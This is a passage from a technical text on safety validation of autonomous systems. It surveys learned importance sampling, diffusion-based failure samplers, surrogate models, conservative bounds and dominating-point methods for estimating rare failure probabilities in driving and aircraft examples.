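Splitting samples disturbances from their original distribution and copies the runs that go badly. Importance sampling can instead alter the disturbances at each step of a run, but this requires a rule for altering them. In a learned sampler, a neural network trained on earlier simulations supplies that rule.

### Why a fixed proposal does badly

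Suppose the error X in the braking example builds up over 25 steps. The estimator makes a standard normal error at each step, and X is the sum of these errors divided by 5. X is then still standard normal, and the car crashes when the sum is at least 25. The likelihood ratio of a run becomes a product with one factor per step:

w = [P₀(x₁ | s₀) / Q(x₁ | s₀)] × [P₀(x₂ | s₁) / Q(x₂ | s₁)] × …

xₜ is the disturbance at step t, and sₜ is the state after that disturbance. In this example, the state is the sum so far and the number of steps left. The car's software and the laws of physics are the same under both distributions, so their probabilities cancel.

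A fixed proposal uses the same Q at every step. If Q has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the product of the per-step weights is exp(12.5 − 5X), the same weight as in the one-step version, so 570 runs again give a relative error of 10%. Multiplying many weights therefore doesn't increase the error when the same shift suits every step.

Now suppose the car also crashes when the sum is −25 or less, because it brakes hard for no reason and the car behind hits it. The failure probability doubles to 5.73 in ten million. A proposal with mean 1 almost never produces the second kind of crash, so its estimate is half the true value. A proposal with mean 0 and a larger standard deviation produces both kinds, but even the best standard deviation, about 1.32, needs nearly nine million runs. Two proposals with means 1 and −1, each supplying half the runs, bring the number back to 570.

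Separate proposals don't help when the best way to shift the disturbances depends on what has happened so far in the run. For example, an aircraft's automatic ground-avoidance system first levels the wings and then pulls up. A false reading of the roll angle does the most harm just before the pull-up, but a fixed proposal can't target that moment, so it has to distort the reading throughout the flight. Every unnecessary distortion adds to the variance of the importance weights, and a single run can involve 1,200 disturbances.

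### The ideal proposal

Let v(s) be the probability that a run now in state s will end in failure if all later disturbances come from the base distribution. It equals 1 in a failed state and 0 once a run has ended safely. Anywhere else, it is the average of v over the possible next states:

v(s) = sum over x of P₀(x | s) × v(s′)

where s′ is the state that disturbance x leads to. The ideal proposal makes each disturbance more or less likely according to the danger of that next state:

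Q*(x | s) = P₀(x | s) × v(s′) / v(s)

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) prove in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* that this proposal generates exactly the failure distribution. Under Q*, the likelihood ratio at one step is v(s) / v(s′). Multiplying these ratios over a whole run cancels the intermediate values and leaves v(s₀) / v(s_N), where s_N is the final state. A failing run ends with v(s_N) = 1, so its weight is v(s₀), which is p. Runs that end safely never occur, because Q* assigns zero probability to any step into a state with v = 0.

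The table shows the ideal proposal in the 25-step example, with crashes only at sums of 25 or more, when ten steps remain.

| Sum after 15 steps | Probability of a crash, v | Mean of the next error under Q* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in a million | 1.56 |
| 15 | 8 in 10,000 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 5.7% | 0.63 |
| 30 | 94% | 0.04 |

The ideal proposal pushes a run hard if it is behind and barely at all if it has already gone far enough. When crashes can happen on both sides, it also sets the direction of the push. If the sum is 5 after five steps, a crash on the positive side is nearly 400,000 times as likely as one on the negative side, so almost all the push is in the positive direction.

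The proof assumes that the state contains everything that affects the future, including the software's memory, and that the disturbance completely determines the next state. When some randomness remains outside the sampler's control, the best proposal changes. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) works out the case where the sampler controls only the starting condition x, from which the system fails with probability f(x). The best proposal is then proportional to P₀(x) × √f(x). Relative to P₀, a start that fails 1% of the time is sampled a tenth as often as one that always fails, rather than a hundredth as often, because its outcome varies and its failure probability takes more runs to estimate.

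In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward, and a value function gives the expected reward from each state. If the actions are disturbances and the only reward is 1 for a failure, the value function under the base distribution is v. Ordinary reinforcement learning would look for the disturbances with the highest value, which amounts to falsification and tends to settle on one kind of failure. The ideal proposal instead samples every dangerous disturbance in proportion to its probability.

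Computing v exactly is no easier than the original problem, since v(s₀) is the failure probability. *Accelerated Markov Chain Monte Carlo Simulation via Neural Network-Driven Importance Sampling* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for rare transitions in general, where v is called the committor function. An approximation of v is still useful, because the weights correct for its errors as long as the proposal doesn't exclude any failures.

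For small problems, dynamic programming calculates v by working backwards from the failed states. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer applied it to a car turning left across traffic, with positions and speeds rounded to 15 values each. Each vehicle had 900 possible states, so two vehicles had 810,000 combinations and five had about 590 trillion. For five vehicles, they solved the problem for the turning car and one other vehicle at a time, and trained a neural network to combine the solutions.

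### Reinforcement learning estimators with several proposals

Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, replaced the table of states with neural networks. Their policy-gradient method is close to the cross-entropy method, except that the network reads the current state before it sets the distribution of the next disturbance:

1. Train the network to imitate the base distribution, so that the first weights are close to 1.
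2. Draw 200 runs from the current proposal and compute their weights.
3. Set a provisional threshold that a fixed fraction of the runs reaches.
4. Adjust the network to make the disturbances in those runs more likely, in proportion to each run's weight.
5. Repeat until the total reaches 50,000 runs, then compute the importance sampling estimate from all of them.

The estimate can include the training runs because each batch comes from a proposal fixed before the batch began. The early batches still add variance because they contain few failures.

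Their value-based method learns v directly. A second network predicts the probability of failure after each disturbance, and training pulls each prediction towards the average prediction one step later. The proposal then moves towards P₀(x | s) × v(s′) / v(s). This method can learn from old runs as well as new ones, and it updates after every 20 runs.

Either method can train several proposals together. Each proposal generates an equal share of the runs, and a run's weight is P₀ divided by the run's average density under all the proposals. After every batch, the algorithm assigns each run to the proposal most likely to have produced it, then trains each proposal only on the runs assigned to it.

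The test system was an inverted pendulum, a rod that a simple controller balances upright while random torques disturb it at each of 20 steps. It can fall left or right, and it falls in about 2 of every 100,000 runs. Corso and colleagues compared their methods with a cross-entropy method whose proposal ignores the state. The table gives the average absolute error over ten repetitions, as a fraction of the true probability.

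| Torques | Method | 1 proposal | 2 proposals | 4 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Cross-entropy | 52% | 25% | 34% |
| Continuous | Policy gradient | 51% | 10% | 14% |
| Continuous | Value-based | 56% | 30% | 34% |
| One of five values | Cross-entropy | 51% | 62% | 52% |
| One of five values | Policy gradient | 22% | 18% | 11% |
| One of five values | Value-based | 43% | 35% | 37% |

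Crude Monte Carlo had an error of about 100% in both versions, as expected when about one run in 50,000 fails.

With continuous torques and a single proposal, the policy-gradient method found only one of the two ways to fall. Its estimates were 51% too low on average, but the ten repetitions differed by only about 2%, so checking whether repeated estimates agreed would not have revealed the error. With a second proposal, the method also found the other way to fall.

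The value-based method gained less from additional proposals. Corso and colleagues think this is because its store of old runs pushed each proposal toward covering both falls. Neither method worked in early trials with many disturbances per step, which rules out most realistic sensor models.

### State-dependent proposals for longer runs

In 2024, Delecki and colleagues addressed the weakest part of this loop, the refit, where one run with an enormous weight can determine the whole update. Their method, SPAIS, also uses a network that turns the state into the mean and covariance of a normal distribution for the next disturbance. It differs in how it chooses the runs that train the network:

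1. Train the network to imitate the base distribution and draw a first set of runs.
2. Draw an equal number of new runs, and store their outcomes and weights for the final estimate.
3. Pair each new run with one from the kept set, and replace the old run with probability min(1, new score / old score).
4. Train the network on the kept set, with every run counting equally.
5. Return to step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, then compute the estimate from all the stored runs.

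The score in step 3 is the run's likelihood ratio multiplied by a smooth version of the failure test:

1 / (1 + exp((f − γ) / β))

This is close to 1 for clear failures and close to 0 for safe runs. With β = 0.01, it still ranks safe runs by how near they came to failing, so the kept set can move towards failure before any run has failed. A run with a huge score takes up only one place in the set, but it can hold that place for many rounds because few new runs will score higher.

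Delecki and colleagues tested four systems with 50,000 runs per estimate and ten repetitions. The systems were the pendulum, a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk, a system that warns pilots of approaching aircraft, and the ground-avoidance system of an F-16 fighter. The last four columns give the average size of the error.

| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Disturbances per run | Crude Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | Policy gradient | SPAIS |
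|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 | 20 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Crosswalk | 5.9 | 500 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Approaching aircraft | 2.2 | 40 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 | 6.6 | 1,200 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

On the pendulum, the policy-gradient method's error of 47% is close to the 51% it had in 2022 with one proposal. With two proposals, its error was 10%, so SPAIS is probably not much better than the older method at its best on this problem, although SPAIS covers both falls with a single proposal. Both methods used normal distributions that depend on the state, so the improvement more likely comes from the training than from the form of the proposal.

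The result for the F-16 is much stronger, because no other method in the comparison came close to its accuracy. The trained proposal increases the error in the measured roll angle just before the controller pulls up, which delays the manoeuvre. Crude Monte Carlo would need about a million runs for similar accuracy, roughly twenty times as many as the trained proposal.

These percentages are rough because they come from only ten repetitions. The formula for crude Monte Carlo predicts an average error of about 45% on both the crosswalk and the F-16, but the experiments gave 28% on the crosswalk and 74% on the F-16. The reference probabilities are also uncertain. Each comes from ten million ordinary runs. For the pendulum, only about 200 of those runs failed, so its reference probability has a relative error of 7%, which is larger than the error the table gives for SPAIS.

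All four failures are common enough for crude Monte Carlo to check the estimates. The tests don't show how SPAIS performs at one failure in a billion, where the kept set would have to move much further to reach failure.

### Diffusion-based failure sampling

A sampler that draws the disturbance at each step from a normal distribution can produce only simple patterns of disturbance from any given state. Diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise in steps, can represent far more complicated patterns.

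Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, trained such a model to generate all the disturbances of a run at once. The model also receives a target safety value, so an engineer can request a run that is barely safe or one that fails. Their method, DiFS, works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 sequences of disturbances from the base distribution, simulate them and record their safety values.
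2. Set a provisional threshold that 30% or 50% of the runs reach, depending on the problem, and train the model.
3. Request 10,000 new sequences, with target values spread evenly between the provisional threshold and the real failure threshold γ.
4. Simulate them and record the safety values they actually produce, which may be far from the targets.
5. Tighten the threshold, and retrain the model on the dangerous runs from every round so far.
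6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the provisional threshold reaches γ.

The targets help the model learn how disturbances change as safety falls, even from runs that have not failed. In a test with two inputs, DiFS needed four rounds on average with targets and eight without them.

The other test systems were a pendulum, a car crossing an intersection, a lunar lander and the F-16. The last three had between 96 and 1,200 disturbances per run. Delecki and colleagues compared DiFS with a cross-entropy method whose proposal mixes two normal distributions, and with adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely failure. To check whether the generated failures resembled real ones, they collected 1,000 failures of each system with crude Monte Carlo and measured coverage, the share of these failures that had a generated failure nearby.

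DiFS had the highest coverage on all five problems. The other two methods had coverage below 50% on the lander, the pendulum and the two-input test, where failures come in separate groups. At least 66% of the runs DiFS generated were failures, even for the lander, which fails about once in 1.8 million ordinary runs. Adaptive stress testing also made the lander fail often, but mostly in the same way.

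DiFS cannot react during a run because it generates the whole sequence of disturbances before the simulation starts. It therefore has to anticipate how the system will respond. Two later projects instead give the model the current traffic as input. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a model to generate collisions at an intersection from any starting positions of two vehicles. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) compresses models of this kind into faster ones that run inside the car, where a planner uses the generated failures to choose safer actions. In simulation, the planner had fewer failures and fewer delays than a standard driving model.

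### From failing runs to a probability

The policy-gradient method, the value-based method and SPAIS all return a failure probability. They draw disturbances from distributions with a known density, so they can weight every run. DiFS returns only failing runs. The 66% is a property of the trained model and doesn't measure how often the lander fails in normal operation. On the lander, DiFS took 100,000 runs. Crude Monte Carlo took two billion runs and 520 days of computing, but it also produced the failure probability.

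Calculating the failure probability requires the sampler's density, at least in one small region, as the braking example shows. Suppose a perfect sampler produces errors of 5 or more in their true proportions. An engineer can find by counting that 5.05% of them lie between 5 and 5.01. A table of the normal distribution gives the base probability of that interval as 0.145 in ten million. Dividing this probability by 5.05% gives the exact failure probability, 2.87 in ten million.

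With one input, the density can be estimated by counting the samples that fall in each small region. With 1,200 inputs, no two samples will fall in the same region, so the density has to be computed from the model. A diffusion model can reach the same sequence through countless paths of noise, and the sequence's density is an integral over all of them. The integral can be approximated, but small errors build up. If the computed density is wrong by 0.1% per disturbance, always in the same direction, the weight of a run with 1,200 disturbances is wrong by a factor of 3.3.

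An engineer who has the density can use the trained model as a proposal for ordinary importance sampling. It then matters more that the model covers all the kinds of failure than that a large share of its samples are failures. On the two-input test, about one in six real failures had no DiFS-generated failure nearby. If the model rarely generates failures like these, an estimate of p from a moderate number of samples will usually be too low.

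Normalizing flows are a simpler option because they give an exact density for every sample they generate. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) combines several flows and adds a penalty that pushes them towards different failure modes. It needs neither gradients nor initial failures, and it returns a weighted estimate of the failure probability. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) first trains a flow on simulated runs, up to 500,000 for a racing car, and then searches for failures among the simple random numbers that the flow takes as input. It estimates the failure probability under the distribution that the flow has learned, which may be least accurate in the tail.

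### Learning from weaker versions of the system

These training loops all rely on a safety measure that shows how close a run came to failing. For systems without one, Uesato and colleagues used failures from early in the learned controller's training. Such failures are common, and developers usually have them on record.

They trained a network on this record to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. They then used its prediction f̂ for the finished controller to choose tests. To estimate p, their method draws starts from the base distribution, accepts each with probability √f̂, simulates the accepted ones, and weights the failures to correct for the selection. Rejecting most starts is practical because a prediction takes almost no computation compared with a simulation.

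One test system was a simulated humanoid that had to stay upright. The finished controller fell once in 110,000 runs, after fewer than 300,000 runs of training. The other test system was a racing simulator, where failure meant hitting a wall.

| Task | Racing car, random tests | Racing car, with predictor | Humanoid, random tests | Humanoid, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure (median runs) | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
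| Estimate p within a factor of 3, at 95% confidence | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The predictor made finding a failure of the humanoid robot over 3,000 times more efficient, but estimating the failure probability only 34 times more efficient. A search can stop at the first failure, whereas estimating the probability requires enough samples of every kind of failure.

The method assumes that the finished controller fails in much the same situations as its earlier versions. Suppose half of the failures happen in familiar situations, where the predicted failure probability is 25%, and half in a situation that the earlier versions handled well, where it is one in a million. The method accepts half of the familiar starts and one in 1,000 of the others, so familiar failures will outnumber new ones by 500 to one in the sample. With 100 failures, there is about an 80% chance that none is of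 the new kind, in which case the estimate is half the true probability.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is not enough when new failures look nothing like old ones. They note that predictors trained on weaker controllers tend to overestimate the risk and that the humanoid's predictor gives higher values for unfamiliar starts, which offers some protection. They also suggest running crude Monte Carlo alongside, which at most doubles the amount of testing but helps only if failures are common enough for crude Monte Carlo to find.

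Later measurements suggest that the assumption can fail badly. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 4,547 starts recorded during a parking controller's training and reran them with the finished controller. More than half of the starts recorded as failures, 71 in all, now passed. Another 20 starts that had passed during training now failed, and these make up roughly 30% of the finished controller's failures in this set.

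DreamTest uses more of the training record than earlier successors to Uesato's predictor, which learned only which starts had failed. It trains a world model, a network that predicts how a run unfolds step by step, then uses it to predict several runs from each start and gives the start a failure score based on them. With the same number of real simulations, DreamTest found between 22% and 79% more new failures than the best earlier predictor on three systems. It is a falsification method, so it searches for failures but does not estimate their probability. Its score could in principle replace f̂ in the estimator of Uesato and colleagues, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

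In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) make the weaker version deliberately. They study language models, which choose each word at random from a distribution that depends on the words so far. They alter the tested model's weights until it produces the rare event more often, then use the altered model as the proposal. The likelihood ratio is again a product over steps, so they limit how far the altered model departs from the original at each word, and tighten the limit when the effective sample size falls.

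For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, this method was on average over 800 times as efficient as crude Monte Carlo, training included. The estimates were still coarse, as 95% of them typically fell within a factor of 16 of the true value when each used 128 samples. The method needs access to the model's weights and a smooth signal that points towards the event, so it does not suit a black box. For a car or an aircraft, it would cover only failures that arise from randomness in the controller itself, and many controllers are deterministic.

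## Surrogate models and guarantees against missed failure regions

The learned samplers typically used tens of thousands of simulator runs for each estimate, which is too many when the simulator renders every camera image. Engineers can instead fit a surrogate model, a fast approximation of the simulator, to a few hundred simulator runs and evaluate it millions of times.

### How a surrogate replaces the simulator

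The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Simulate m chosen inputs and record the safety measure f for each.
2. Fit a model f̂ that predicts f from the input.
3. Draw n new inputs, from the base distribution or from a proposal, and compute f̂ for each.
4. Report the share with f̂ at or below γ, weighted by the likelihood ratio if the inputs came from a proposal.

Only the first step uses the simulator, so n can be as large as the engineer likes. *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (Bousquet, 2024) reviews the usual choices for f̂, including quadratic functions, Gaussian processes and neural networks. A Gaussian process gives a predicted value and a standard deviation for every untested input. The standard deviation grows with distance from the tested inputs, so it shows where the prediction is unreliable. The computation needed to fit a Gaussian process grows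 with the cube of m, which limits the number of runs it can use.

Suppose the example car crashes when X is at least 5, as before, and also when X is −4 or less, because it brakes needlessly. The second kind of crash has a probability of 3.17 in 100,000, so p rises to about 3.2 in 100,000. An engineer could simulate the 13 whole-number errors from −6 to 6 and find crashes at both ends. Five more runs at each boundary, each halving the gap between the closest safe run and crash, would locate both boundaries to within 1/32. These 23 runs would give p to within about 14%. Crude Monte Carlo needs about three million runs for a relative error of 10%.

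This works because there is one input and nothing unexpected happens between neighbouring tests. A grid this coarse can easily miss a failure region as narrow as the one between 5 and 5.01 in the car with the backup radar. The same grid would take 169 runs with two inputs and about 50 million billion with 15.

### Bayesian safety validation

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, choose the tests more economically. They fit a Gaussian process to the pass or fail results so far and turn its output into a predicted probability of failure for every input. Three rules then pick the next tests:

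- **Uncertainty exploration** tests the input where the model's standard deviation is largest.
- **Boundary refinement** tests an input near the predicted border between passing and failing, with a preference for inputs that are likely in normal operation.
- **Failure region sampling** draws an input at random from the predicted failure region, in proportion to its density under P₀.

The first rule searches for undiscovered failure regions, while the other two improve the model where its errors affect p most. After the last round, importance sampling on the fitted model estimates the failure probability without further simulation. The method also returns the failing runs it found and the most likely failure.

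Moss and colleagues tried the method on a neural network that detects runways in camera images, with the aircraft's glide slope angle and its distance from the runway as the inputs. They intended the results to help certify learned components in an autonomous cargo aircraft. The method works well with two inputs because a few hundred tests can cover a two-dimensional space. When every second of a run has its own disturbance, there are so many inputs that covering the space becomes impractical, and the first rule then offers little protection against a missed region.

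### How surrogate error enters the estimate

A surrogate can be wrong in two ways, by predicting a failure for a safe run or by predicting safety for a failing one. With unlimited draws from the surrogate, the error in the estimate is exactly

p̂ − p = P₀(false alarm) − P₀(missed failure)

Extra draws do not reduce either term. Overall accuracy gives almost no information about them, because a surrogate that labels every run of the original braking example safe is correct 99.99997% of the time but estimates p as zero.

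A surrogate's inaccuracies affect the estimate only near the failure boundary, but even small ones there can change it substantially. Placing the original crash threshold at 5.1 instead of 5 makes the estimate 41% too low, and placing it at 4.9 makes the estimate 67% too high. A surrogate could be very inaccurate for runs with typical errors without changing the estimate, as long as it still predicts that those runs are safe.

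Engineers can remove this bias by using the surrogate only to build a proposal distribution, then running the real simulator on samples drawn from it. This takes hundreds or thousands of extra simulator runs, and if the surrogate has missed a failure region, the proposal will usually miss it too.

### Conservative bounds

For certification, an estimate that may be too low is worse than one that is somewhat too high. Bousquet therefore looks for upper bounds on p, ideally of the same order of magnitude as p. He finds that firm bounds require some knowledge of the safety measure's shape.

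One such property is a limit L on how fast f can change with the inputs. An algorithm can use this limit by rescaling the inputs to fill a cube with sides of length 1 and simulating the centre. If f at the centre of a cube with side s exceeds the threshold by more than L × s/2, every run in that cube is safe. If f is below the threshold by more than that, every run in the cube fails. Otherwise, the algorithm splits the cube into smaller ones and repeats the test on each. The total probability of inputs outside the cubes proven safe is an upper bound on p.

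With d inputs and n runs, the guaranteed gap between the upper and lower bounds shrinks as n^(−1/(d−1)), and no algorithm with the same assumptions can guarantee a faster rate. Reducing the gap tenfold takes ten times as many runs with two inputs and ten billion times as many with 11. Bousquet knows of only one application, a toy problem with one input and a failure probability of about one in 1,000. The limit L is also hard to establish for a black box, and no finite L exists if the result jumps when a detector loses an object. Researchers can compute L for many neural networks, but using a surrogate's L bounds the surrogate's failure probability rather than the system's.

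Another useful property is monotonicity, which means that increasing a given input always moves the run in the same direction, towards failure or away from it. One safe run then proves that all milder runs are safe, and one failure proves that all more extreme runs fail. In tests Bousquet reports with a known p of 5 in 10,000, the gap between the lower and upper bounds on p after 200 steps was 4% of p with two inputs, 2.7 times p with three and 8.6 times p with four.

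When neither property is available, an engineer can make the surrogate deliberately pessimistic. The method that Bousquet adapts uses n fresh test runs from the base distribution:

1. Compute f̂ − f for each test run. A positive value means that the surrogate was too optimistic.
2. Subtract the largest positive value from every prediction.
3. Estimate the failure probability with the lowered predictions.

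Bousquet's printed formula gives the error the opposite sign, which would leave a surrogate that is always too optimistic uncorrected.

With confidence 1 − α, the lowered surrogate is too optimistic on at most a fraction (C/n) × ln(n/α) of runs, where n is the number of test runs and C is a constant below 6. Adding this fraction to the estimate gives an upper bound on p. But with 10,000 test runs, 95% confidence and C = 6, the fraction is 0.7%, so the bound cannot fall below that. Reducing the fraction to 2.87 in ten million would take about 480 million test runs, more than crude Monte Carlo needs to estimate p within 10%. The lowered surrogate is a sensible precaution, but the formal guarantee needs too many test runs to be practical for very rare failures.

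### Wrong without warning

Importance sampling with the real simulator has no surrogate bias, but its estimate can be just as wrong and still look reliable. An engineer who considers only late braking might use the normal proposal centred at 5 for the car that crashes at 5 or above and at −4 or below. After 570 runs, the estimate would be about 2.9 in ten million, with an apparent relative error of 10%. The true p is 3.2 in 100,000, about 110 times higher.

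The estimator is still unbiased, but only because its average over all possible batches includes enormous estimates that are too rare to see in practice. A run from this proposal has about a one in nine billion billion chance of reaching −4. Such a run would have a weight of about 130 trillion, and the engineer would report a probability above 200 billion. The theoretical relative error after 570 runs is about 300 million, but the error calculated from the sample is 10%, because every crash in the sample comes from the same side.

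Repeated estimates would agree with each other, as they did in the pendulum test, and ten times as many runs would make the engineer more confident in the wrong estimate without correcting it.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove that this is a general pattern. Their theorem covers a standard normal X and a system that fails when X ≥ c or X ≤ −kc, with k between 0 and 3. The proposal is normal with mean c and standard deviation 1. As c grows:

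- The true variance of one run's score, divided by p², grows exponentially.
- The estimate settles near P(X ≥ c), which is less than p. The chance that it differs from that value by more than a fraction ε is at most of order c/(nε²).
- The variance that the engineer calculates from the sample, divided by the squared estimate, grows only in proportion to c, except with a similarly small probability.

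The car has c = 5 and k = 0.8. The error from missing a region depends on k. When k is 1, the estimate is half the true value. When k is 1.2, the missed crashes start at −6 and make up 0.3% of p, so missing them hardly matters in practice, even though the theoretical variance is still enormous. The error is dangerous when k is below 1, as it is for the car, because the missed failures are then more common than the ones found.

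Adaptive methods have the same problem. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested a system with two inputs and two separate groups of failures, with failure probabilities as low as 4 in 10²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single normal proposal found only one group and underestimated the failure probability by about 50%, yet its reported relative error was below 5% in most cases. Adaptive splitting underestimated the probability by 30% to 40%. The cross-entropy method did well when its proposal combined two normal distributions.

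A batch of ordinary runs is a simple partial defence against missed failures. In 100,000 crude Monte Carlo runs of the car, the chance of at least one crash is 96%. If p really were 2.9 in ten million, that chance would be only 3%, so even one crash would be strong evidence that the estimate had missed some failures. This check works only if the missed failures are common enough to appear in a practical number of runs.

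### Dominating points

The remedy is a proposal with one component for each part of the failure region. Dominating points make precise where those components should go.

Suppose that all the inputs are independent standard normal variables. The density is then highest at the origin and falls with distance. Take a failing point a and draw the plane through a at right angles to the line from the origin. The far side of this plane consists of all x with a·(x − a) ≥ 0. A set of failing points is a dominating set if:

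- each point has the highest density of all failing points on the far side of its own plane
- every failing point lies on the far side of at least one of the planes
- removing any point from the set would break the second condition.

The car has two dominating points, 5 and −4. A convex failure region that excludes the origin has only one dominating point, regardless of the number of inputs, because the whole region lies beyond the plane through its most likely point. For other normal distributions, the same definition applies after rescaling the inputs.

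Now let the proposal be an equal mixture of r normal distributions, one centred at each dominating point. A failing run x on the far side of the plane through a has a weight of at most

w(x) ≤ r × exp(−|a|²/2 − a·(x − a)) ≤ r × exp(−|a|²/2)

The second inequality holds because a·(x − a) is never negative there. Therefore, no failing run can have an enormous weight. For the car, the weight is at most 2 × exp(−8), or 0.00067, compared with 130 trillion for the proposal centred only at 5. An equal mixture centred at 5 and −4 needs about 980 runs for a relative error of 10%.

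This also explains why the method is efficient at very low probabilities. As failures become rarer, p shrinks roughly like exp(−|a|²/2), where a is the dominating point nearest the origin, so the largest possible weight shrinks almost as fast as p. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* that the mean squared score divided by p² then grows at most polynomially with the failure threshold. In the original braking example, moving the crash threshold from 5 to 6 raises the number of runs needed from 350 million to 100 billion for crude Monte Carlo, but only from 570 to 690 for importance sampling centred at the threshold.

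The drawback is the factor r, because each extra component leaves fewer runs for the others. A proposal with hundreds of unnecessary components can be hundreds of times less efficient than a well-chosen one.

### Finding the points by optimisation

A black box does not reveal its dominating points, but a neural network or random forest with known parameters does. Bai and colleagues find them one at a time:

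1. Find the failing point with the highest density.
2. Exclude everything on the far side of its plane.
3. Find the highest-density failing point in what remains, and repeat until no failing point is left.

Each search is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can take only whole values. Most common networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero or pass their input through. If the input v lies between known limits l and u, with l negative, four inequalities and a variable z that equals 0 or 1 describe the neuron's output y exactly:

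y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ uz, y ≤ v − l(1 − z)

The inequalities force y = v when z = 1 and y = 0 when z = 0. A chain of such inequalities describes the entire network.

A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the gap is below 20 metres, and the results lead to a leaf that holds a number. Here the integer variables record the test results, further constraints select exactly one leaf in each tree, and the weighted sum of the selected leaves' values must reach the failure limit.

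In both cases the number of variables grows linearly with the number of neurons or tree nodes, but the worst-case solving time grows exponentially. When the solver finishes, it has proved that the model contains no further failure region.

Bai and colleagues tested the method on a function with two failure regions. They trained a forest and a network on the same 2,601 points, and the search found two dominating points in each model. The points in the first region nearly coincide, at (0, 4.15) and (0.11, 4.16). In the second region they are farther apart, at (3.75, 3.55) for the forest and (4.19, 3.59) for the network. With standard normal inputs, the forest's point would have a density about 6.5 times as high as the network's. No sampling method can remove this difference because it comes from the surrogates, and each estimate would be accurate for its own model.

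A larger test measured how often random noise changes a classifier's answer for a telescope image described by ten numbers. The random forest had 53 dominating points, and a network with only two hidden layers of 20 neurons had 217. With 50,000 samples, the confidence intervals were narrow for both.

### Deep-PrAE

Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE) combines these ideas for a black-box system. Arief and colleagues fit a neural network to the system's failure region, find the network's dominating points, and estimate an upper bound on p. They deliberately make the fitted region too large because fitting errors could still cause the method to miss a failure.

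The enlargement rests on orthogonal monotonicity, the assumption that if a run fails, so does every run in which all the inputs are at least as extreme. A safe run then proves that the whole box between it and the origin is safe. The method works as follows:

1. Collect labelled runs near failure, for example from the cross-entropy method or splitting.
2. Draw the box for every safe run. The union of the boxes is certainly safe.
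3. Train a ReLU network to predict which inputs fail.
4. Set the network's cut-off as high as possible while every input that it classifies as safe still lies inside the union of boxes.
5. Find all the dominating points of the region that the network classifies as failing.
6. Draw runs from the mixture centred at those points, and estimate the probability of that region.

After step 4, the network cannot classify a failing run as safe, so its failure region is an outer approximation: it contains every real failure and has a probability of at least p. In the original braking example, if the most extreme safe run has an error of 4.7, the method reports the probability of an error of at least 4.7. That is 1.3 in a million, about 4.5 times the true value.

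Step 6 does not use the simulator. Its relative error measures how precisely the method has computed the bound. The distance between the bound and p depends on the labelled runs and the network. A poor network gives a correct but very high bound.

The boxes alone would also give a valid upper bound, but the edge of their union has many corners, and each corner can add a dominating point. In the two-input test, using only the boxes required 64 dominating points, compared with two for Deep-PrAE, and gave an upper bound up to two orders of magnitude higher. The true value lay between Deep-PrAE's lower and upper bounds in every case. A variant that built its proposal distribution from the two points and checked each run against the real system matched the best cross-entropy estimate, but it has no guarantee.

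The longer paper extends the method from normally distributed inputs to other light-tailed distributions and adds harder tests. In one, a system with five inputs fails whenever the input point is far enough from the origin in any direction, so it has infinitely many dominating points. Arief and colleagues report that cross-entropy proposals with 25, 50 and 75 components all underestimated the failure probability. Deep-PrAE gave valid upper bounds with networks of 10, 15 and 20 hidden neurons, using 49, 80 and 153 dominating points respectively. Larger networks gave tighter bounds but needed more components.

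### The driving experiment

In the driving test, a simulated autonomous car follows another vehicle for 60 seconds. The driver in front changes acceleration every four seconds, which gives 15 normally distributed inputs. The autonomous car uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that sets acceleration from its speed, the gap and the closing speed. A crash occurs when the gap falls below zero.

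With 10,000 runs per method, crude Monte Carlo produced no crashes. Splitting and the cross-entropy method with a single normal proposal gave stable estimates, but both were lower than those from a 64-component cross-entropy proposal and from the variant of Deep-PrAE that checks runs against the simulator. Missed failure regions usually make estimates too low, so Arief and colleagues conclude that the two lower estimates are wrong. This is reasonable, but the true crash probability is unknown.

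Deep-PrAE found 42 dominating points when the car's braking was limited to 2 metres per second squared, compared with 5,644 for the boxes alone. Its search took a quarter of the time, and its relative error was about a third as large. Arief and colleagues calculate that their method would need 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds to check whether the crash rate is below one in 100 million with a relative error of about 1%, while crude Monte Carlo would need 3.7 months. They define relative error as the variance divided by the squared mean, so their 1% may correspond to a standard error of 10%.

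The experiment shows that the method can handle 15 inputs, but it is an easier test than a learned system would be, because the controller is a fixed formula that receives the exact gap. The brakes are also very weak compared with typical hard braking, which is about 8 metres per second squared.

### How far real systems meet the assumptions

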